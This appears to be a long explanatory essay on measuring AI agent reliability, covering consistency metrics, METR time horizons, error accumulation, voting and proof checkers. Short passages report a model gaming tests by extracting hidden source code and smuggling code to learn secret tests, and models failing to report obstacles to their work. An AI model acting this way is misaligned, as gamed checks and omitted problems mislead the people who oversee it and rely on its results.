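Pass^k covers only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton studied how engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge whether a system is dependable, and identified four dimensions of reliability. Consistency means behaving the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means coping with changed conditions. Predictability means that an agent's confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, means limited harm when it fails. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

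| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
| | Actions (two metrics) | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs, either in the mix of actions or in their order |
| | Resources | exp(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities |
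| Robustness | Faults, environment and wording (three metrics) | Accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
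| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in tasks where it did break a rule |

The outcome formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* = 0.5. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². A task that a model passes in four of five runs scores 0.36.

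Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, which is the ability to assign higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user choose which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability, which is measured by the Brier score. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

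The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that remained after an audit of the answer key. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs, software simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors, or changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

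Accuracy rose steadily over these 24 months of releases, but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Agents that could complete a task often failed when they tried it again. They usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied widely.

Newer models have improved more at estimating how often they fail (calibration) than at telling which tasks they have failed (discrimination). Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. It generally improved on τ-bench, but for most models there, keeping only high-confidence answers worked no better than keeping answers at random.

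The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

Most models tolerated tool faults well, but some lost accuracy when a user worded the task differently. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive. The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search, while the limited set of tools on τ-bench gives an agent fewer ways to go wrong.

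Both results are less clear than they look. The published fault-injection code introduces a fault in one call in five, but it then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an error would reach the agent in about 2% of calls. If the experiments used this code as written, they were a mild test of fault tolerance.

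The paraphrases did not always preserve the task, so some of the measured sensitivity to wording may come from changes in the task itself. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a paraphrase asks directly about Paris, which is easier. Other paraphrases could make a question harder by leaving something out.

### What the newer results add

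Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, still covered the same 15 agents in late November 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

The final version of the study also corrected two problems. Agents had been able to find the GAIA answers, either in a file stored with the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and the team blocked both. The original outcome metric had scored a task as zero unless all five runs agreed. Outcome scores from the early version, which ranged from 30% to 75%, are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

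The choice of scale partly determines how slow progress in reliability looks. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Every agent scores high on robustness, which raises the overall reliability scores and narrows the gaps between them. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31.

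Newer models also seem to have made faster progress on at least one measure of consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had an accuracy of 46% and a pass^20 of 12%, while GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, had 58% and 47%. In nine months, accuracy rose by 12 points and pass^20 by 35. These results cover one company's models on one benchmark and don't measure calibration or harm, but they are a good reason not to assume that the Princeton finding about consistency holds for the current generation.

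### Full marks for failing every time

An agent that fails every task on every run has *p* = 0, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, a perfect score. The score would be the same if the agent gave a different wrong answer each time, because the formula uses only success and failure. If the agent also reported zero confidence, its Brier score would be perfect too.

Rabanser and colleagues intended their metrics to be independent of capability, so that a weak system could count as reliable within its range. This is reasonable for a system that does a few things dependably, but an agent that never succeeds has no such range, so its consistency score is meaningless without its accuracy.

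The effect appears in real results. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 17% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, while GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 71% and an outcome consistency of 0.71. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and another possible explanation is that they get high consistency scores by failing the same tasks every time. The study gives this some support, since some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions, probably because they kept failing them.

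Five runs also overstate the consistency of an inconsistent agent. An agent with exactly a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its measured score averages 0.2 because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all five agree by luck.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning on patient records, separately reports how often all runs agree on the right verdict (pass^k) and how often they all agree on a wrong one. These two figures would distinguish, for example, a system that is consistently right in 85% of cases and consistently wrong in 5% from one that is consistently right in 50% and consistently wrong in 40%, even though both have an agreement rate of 90%.

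### Is a separate measure needed?

Rabanser and colleagues respond to one objection that measuring reliability separately is unnecessary because a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be consistent and could be fully confident every time. But they reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Until models reach 100% accuracy, two with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If a model always fails the same identifiable tasks, developers can fix those failures or keep the model away from those tasks, which they can't do if the failures are unpredictable.

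The reply is convincing at 90% accuracy but less so at higher accuracy. The table shows the range of pass^k possible at each accuracy, assuming independent runs.

| Accuracy | Possible pass^8 | Possible pass^1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% to 90% | Almost 0% to 90% |
| 99% | 92% to 99% | 0.004% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% to 99.9% | 37% to 99.9% |
| 99.999% | 99.99% to 99.999% | 99% to 99.999% |

At 99% accuracy, the pattern of failures matters little to someone who repeats a task eight times, but a great deal to someone who repeats it a thousand times. This fits the view of Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper*, an essay about the study. They think reliability would stop being a separate concern for high-stakes unattended work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

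They also acknowledge that they might be wrong, since agents would be fully reliable in about three years if the trend in their data continued in a straight line. They expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They present this as an expectation, which their study can't settle.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may cope badly when something blocks them. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can give each dimension a different weight or leave it out. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the case for their overall score, because if a novelist and a bank should weight the metrics differently, no single ranking of agents by reliability can serve both.

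### Agents that are consistently wrong

Consistency itself includes more than one property. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python software, with five runs per task. It measured how much the number of steps varied between runs (pace), how similar the commands were (procedure), and how similar the resulting code changes, or patches, were (product).

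| Model | Variation in pace | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 18% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 97% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 100% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 70% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 99% | 18% |

Across the 200 combinations of model and task, variation in the number of steps had a correlation of only 0.14 with differences in commands and almost none with differences in patches. Claude's number of steps varied the least but its patches were the least similar, while Gemini's number of steps varied much more and its patches were the most similar. A company that monitored only the number of steps would learn almost nothing about whether an agent was producing the same work each time.

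None of the three measures shows whether the work is correct. On 19 of the 50 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed the tests. Llama 4 did this on 33 tasks, Claude on seven and Gemini on four. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure, because nothing crashes and the patch looks plausible. It accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's.

In one case, the software silently converted a certain kind of table data, and the right fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that the behavior would change in future. It made this mistake in all five runs, after 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

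Retrying helped less than it would have if the failures had been random. If each try had independently succeeded at Claude's average rate on every bug, three tries would have fixed about 96% of the bugs. Instead, at least one of three tries worked on 74%. For GPT-5, the figures are 83% and 58%.

Mehta attributes the silent failures to a fixed misreading of the task, citing the fact that an agent's failed patches for one bug are much more alike than its patches for unrelated bugs. This is weak evidence, since any two attempts at the same bug will tend to edit the same code. A better comparison is with tasks where the agent failed but sometimes submitted nothing, and the patches from the silent failures were more alike than those too. Mehta cannot make this second comparison for GPT-5, because it always submitted a patch. All four models failed eight of the tasks on every run. Some of these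 tasks may be hard for the reason Mehta suggests, but a faulty test would produce the same result.

Simple instructions did little to raise success rates. Asking the agent to explain its understanding of the bug before editing left Claude's success rate at 65% and changed GPT-5's from 44% to 46%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first left its rate at 44%, although its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16.

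Mehta also gave the agents ten bug reports for code in which the bug was already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but even GPT-5, which did best, left the code alone in only 40% of runs. A count of submitted patches would record the unnecessary edits as finished work.

### Choosing a measure for the job

The right measure depends on how the output is used. When a person reviews a draft before using it, average accuracy is a reasonable guide to how often the draft will be usable. If the reviewer will read several drafts and can recognise a good one, pass@k is the better measure, and variation between drafts is an advantage. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because programmers check their suggestions. But the review has to catch the errors, and a hurried programmer may accept a plausible patch that fixes the wrong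 thing. Discrimination therefore still matters, because it helps the reviewer decide where to look.

For unattended work, pass^k is more useful, with *k* chosen to reflect how often the task will recur. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but is unacceptable working on its own. Testers should vary the wording as well as repeat the task, since customers won't use the benchmark's wording. An agent that hands doubtful cases to a person also needs good discrimination, because it can be well calibrated and still unable to identify which cases to hand over.

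A separate minimum for each metric is safer here than one combined score, which would let an agent make up for poor consistency with good robustness. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping the metrics apart and setting the minimums before testing starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. If a company changes an agent's model, prompt or tools, it has to retest whatever the change affects, because the agent's earlier pass^k (the probability that it succeeds on all k attempts at a task) may no longer hold.

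Averages of any kind are a poor guide to rare but severe harm. Even with the Princeton harm metric, a disaster can barely change the score. The metric gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. An agent with 100 minor violations scores 0.75. If one of those violations is instead the deletion of a customer database, the score falls only to about 0.74. Evaluations should report the number of severe failures and the number of tasks the agent attempted. Pan and colleagues point out that public incident reports usually lack the number of tasks, so nobody can calculate failure rates from them.

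A few runs per task will usually miss rare failures. If a prompt leads to a harmful response in 2% of runs, three runs have only a 6% chance of showing it, while 100 runs have an 87% chance. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 225 safety prompts 20 to 100 times each, depending on the temperature. Four older models that looked similar after three runs or fewer had clearly different failure rates after more runs.

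Testing alone can't show that a system meets the very low failure rates some industries demand. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through operation alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so aviation engineers also analyze how each part can fail and what would happen if it did. Rabanser and colleagues say that nobody can yet do this properly for AI agents, because researchers haven't cataloged the ways agents fail.

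## How errors build up over long tasks and how checking removes them

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will still fail most 100-step tasks if the steps are independent and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. The formula is the same as for pass^k, with the steps of one task in place of repeated runs.

Small improvements per step therefore matter a great deal. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how many steps a model can complete with probability *s* if it gets each one right with probability *p*:

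*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

With *s* at 50%, a model that is right on 99% of steps can complete about 69 steps, and one that is right on 99.9% can complete about 693. The second model would score only slightly higher on a benchmark of short questions, although it can handle tasks ten times as long.

### The half-life model

Real tasks are rarely divided into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) measures a task's length by the number of minutes a person would need for it, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms also have a constant chance of decaying, which is why they have a half-life.

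Let *T*₅₀ be the length of task that an agent completes half the time. A task twice as long amounts to two such stretches in a row, so the agent completes it a quarter of the time. In general, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Setting *S*(*t*) equal to a required success rate *q* and taking logarithms gives the longest task that meets the requirement:

*t* = *T*₅₀ × ln *q* / ln 0.5

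For *q* = 0.8, the task length is 0.223/0.693 of *T*₅₀, or about a third. For *q* = 0.99, it is 0.01005/0.693, or about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the task length by about ten. Under this model, an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes.

Under this model, an agent that can finish one day's work may still fail to finish two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both days.

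### METR's time horizons

Ord built the model on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR calls *T*₅₀ the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates it from 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering. METR usually times about four engineers on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded.

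METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Each agent has its own fitted α and β. The 50% and 80% horizons are the times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. Both measure task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

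Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's figures for GPT-5, released that August, were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later.

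The 12-hour estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR has often had to guess how long people would take on them. When METR (2026) introduced the current suite, only 31 of its tasks took eight hours or more. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

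A month later METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its horizon depended heavily on how testers counted runs in which the model cheated. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

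The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

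Horizons on everyday work may also be much shorter, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because they are one commentator's calculation and rely on METR horizons extrapolated from the models' scores on a general capability index. The direction of the gap fits METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

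### How well the half-life model fits

The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error. For GPT-5, the prediction is 44 minutes and the measurement was 25, a much larger gap.

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, endorsed an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one parameter, *k*:

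*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)ᵏ)

With *k* = 1 this is the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6. An agent therefore does better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

The difference is largest at high success rates. The table applies each formula to GPT-5's 50% horizon. The METR curve used here is the one that passes through both measured horizons.

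| Model of failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (half-life) | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Falling hazard, *k* = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |

Hamilton's own fits differed even more, with the falling-hazard model giving a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fits the data slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the falling-hazard model as more plausible before seeing the data, and calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The one-seventieth rule is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate.

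A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard even if agents did not make fewer mistakes as they settled into a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of them and eight hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is about 91 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.5 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. Most of the early failures are on hard tasks, and the long tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

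METR's data show this kind of mixture. Over six runs of each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. Human time is also a poor guide to the difficulty of short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

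People's success rates fall even more slowly, with a *k* of about 0.37. In METR's original data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. A constant hazard would predict a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human data also pool stronger and weaker engineers, which alone would flatten the curve.

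### Repairing mistakes and repeating them

The independence assumption fails in two opposite ways. The first is that agents can repair some errors, so one wrong step doesn't always ruin a task. A coding agent that introduces a bug may see a test fail and fix the code. If an agent fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to an uncorrected error rate of 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

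On the other hand, a mistake can make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

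To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the length of the conversation did not explain their drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, in both large and small models. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

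The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Those models worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models without such training, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Reasoning models could also add far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake every 10,000 steps.

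Nearly all current frontier models reason before answering, so self-conditioning is a weaker objection to them than to older models. The experiment also gave the models no feedback, and a wrong running total looks as plausible as the right one. In programming, by contrast, a bug often causes a crash that reveals the mistake.

To fix a problem, someone also has to know about it. OpenAI found in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models failed more often than an earlier model to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. An unmentioned obstacle is especially harmful early in a long task, because the user and any other agents will build on work they believe is complete.

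### Voting

A simple way to catch errors is to run the model several times and take the majority answer. With three independent runs and an error rate of 10%, the majority is wrong if exactly two runs are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

Five runs bring this down to about 0.9%. Voting helps only when the right answer is more common than the wrong one. If each run is wrong 60% of the time and the wrong answers agree, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

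The timing of the vote also matters. In a task of 100 steps with 99% accuracy per step, a single run succeeds 37% of the time. With three complete runs, at least two succeed only 30% of the time, so a majority vote at the end is worse than a single run. A vote of three after every step cuts the error rate per step to 0.03%, and the whole task then succeeds 97% of the time. This may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues, who let models vote on final totals, saw only marginal gains.

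These figures assume that the runs fail independently. If half of a model's 10% error rate instead comes from questions it always gets wrong, three votes reduce the rate only to about 5.8%, and no number of votes can bring it below 5%.

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of having them vote on an answer, even though one model may know what another doesn't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of hundreds of models, found substantial agreement between pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of such questions, although the two had no publicly stated connection. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may not make voting more effective.

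*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) later found the same problem when 15 small models estimated quantities. Repeated runs of one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them cancels the variation. But the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, so averaging across models does not remove that shared error. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

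In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that this last figure is a ceiling for any method that picks one of the models' answers, because no pick can be right when all the models are wrong. Reaching the ceiling would take a way to recognize the right answer, which a vote doesn't provide.

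Adding more voters cannot overcome a strong correlation either. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyzes models whose errors partly depend on a shared factor, such as how misleading a question is. If each model has an error rate *e* and the shared factor gives a correlation of ρ, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *e* = 10% and ρ = 0.5, the result is 3.5%. An infinite number of such models would do worse than three independent runs.

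Choosing a diverse group of models to vote helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for their diversity with other equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on the very hard benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100 there because they more often failed to reach a majority. On most of the other benchmarks, the reduction in wrong answers was about one per 100 or less.

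### A million steps without an error

When errors are almost independent, voting can be very effective. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution in one go had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

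The system made a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next prompt. No prompt included any earlier moves, so self-conditioning couldn't occur.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls give the same answer (the worst case), the chance that the right answer wins with a lead of *k* is

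1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in a thousand, a single call per move would make about 1,000 mistakes over the puzzle. A lead of two would leave about one. A lead of three would cut the error rate to one in a billion per move, so 99.9% of attempts at the whole puzzle would succeed. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more calls per step.

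The system also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the flagged answers mattered mainly because their errors tended to occur on the same moves. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system solved the puzzle without an error.

Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. They also knew in advance how to divide the task, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Each move had one right answer under the strategy, so a program could count votes by comparing text. The errors were also close to independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both.

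Few tasks have all of these features. Someone debugging a large program doesn't know the steps in advance, and two good fixes may share no code. Meyerson and colleagues accept that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, and say they wanted to test the ability to execute a plan separately from the ability to find one. The experiment shows that a high error rate per call doesn't by itself rule out very long error-free work, but it gives little indication of how well the method would work when finding the plan is the hard part.

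### Proof checkers

Voting works only when the right answer is the model's most common one, but a checker can accept a right answer that the model produces only once in a thousand attempts. Mathematics has the best checkers.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid proof. With a sound checker, an unreliable model's mistakes can waste time and money or leave a theorem unproved, but they can't get a false theorem accepted. If a model finds a valid proof in 1% of independent attempts, 299 attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the kernel will identify it.

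Soundness matters because a checker that accepts even a few wrong answers becomes unreliable when right answers are rare. Suppose a set of software tests accepts every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 5% of those that pass are wrong. If only 1% are correct, 83% of those that pass are wrong, because about five incorrect programs pass for every correct one. Retrying until a program passes doesn't help, since the first one to pass still has an 83% chance of being wrong.

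Models can also learn to exploit a checker that reveals information about its tests. In METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests for its final submission. Passing those tests was then very weak evidence that the program worked.

A proof checker leaves a different gap, because it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Mathematicians have long asked whether any odd number is perfect, meaning that its divisors, including itself, add up to twice the number. Someone might write this condition in Lean as "the sum of the divisors, divided by the number, equals 2". But Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. The divisors of 945 add up to 1,920, and 1,920/945 is about 2.03, which rounds down to 2. Lean would therefore accept a valid proof that 945 satisfies the condition,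 although 945 isn't perfect.

The same thing can happen with software. If a specification says only that a sorting program must return its output in order, a useless program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a formal proof would confirm this. People still have to read the statement being proved, although it is usually much shorter than the proof.

A smaller risk is that someone adds an axiom that assumes the result, or leaves a step blank with a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which exposes both problems. Another small risk is a bug in the kernel, so cautious users run important proofs through a second, independently written checker.

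### Work without a checker

Much valuable work has no equivalent of the kernel. No program can decide whether a research direction is promising or whether a diagnosis fits a patient with ambiguous symptoms. Experts may disagree about such questions, and the evidence to settle them can take years to arrive.

Model performance on METR's newest tasks reflects this difference. Newsroom America reports that models are still improving quickly on tasks that a program can score, partly because developers can use the scores to train them. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and a lack of suitable training data may explain the results just as well as the lack of a checker.

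A checker can sometimes cover part of the work. For example, a program can confirm that every case cited in a legal brief exists and that the quotations match the originals, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the brief makes the right argument.

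## Whether computability theory rules out a flawless model

Checking and voting can greatly reduce a model's error rate, but several papers argue that no technique could reduce it to zero. They draw on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a computer program can solve at all. Whether they are right depends on what "flawless" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

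| Meaning | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | A correct answer to every possible input | A model that settles every mathematical question |
| Never wrong | No false answers, but the model may abstain | A medical model that either answers correctly or says it doesn't know |
| Rarely wrong | An error rate below a stated bound on a stated distribution of inputs | A bank's chatbot that errs on fewer than one in 100,000 of its customers' questions |
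| Right within a domain | A correct answer to every input of a bounded domain | A calculator that multiplies any two ten-digit numbers |

A distribution of inputs specifies how likely each input is to come up. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a model that abstains on every input is never wrong, but it fails the standard of always being right.

### The diagonal argument

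A widely cited impossibility claim comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It concerns models that are always right, and it has five premises:

1. A language model is a program that takes in any text and, after a finite number of steps, puts out a text.
2. Each input has exactly one correct output. The function that pairs inputs with correct outputs is the ground truth. Any other output counts as a hallucination, even "I don't know".
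3. In training, the model sees examples of inputs with their correct outputs. It can see any finite number of them.
4. The ground truth can be any function that a computer can calculate.
5. One wrong output, anywhere among the infinitely many possible inputs, is a failure.

Xu and colleagues use these premises to construct a ground truth for which every model on a list gives at least one wrong answer. A small version needs only three models and three yes-or-no questions.

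| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| True answer | No | Yes | Yes |

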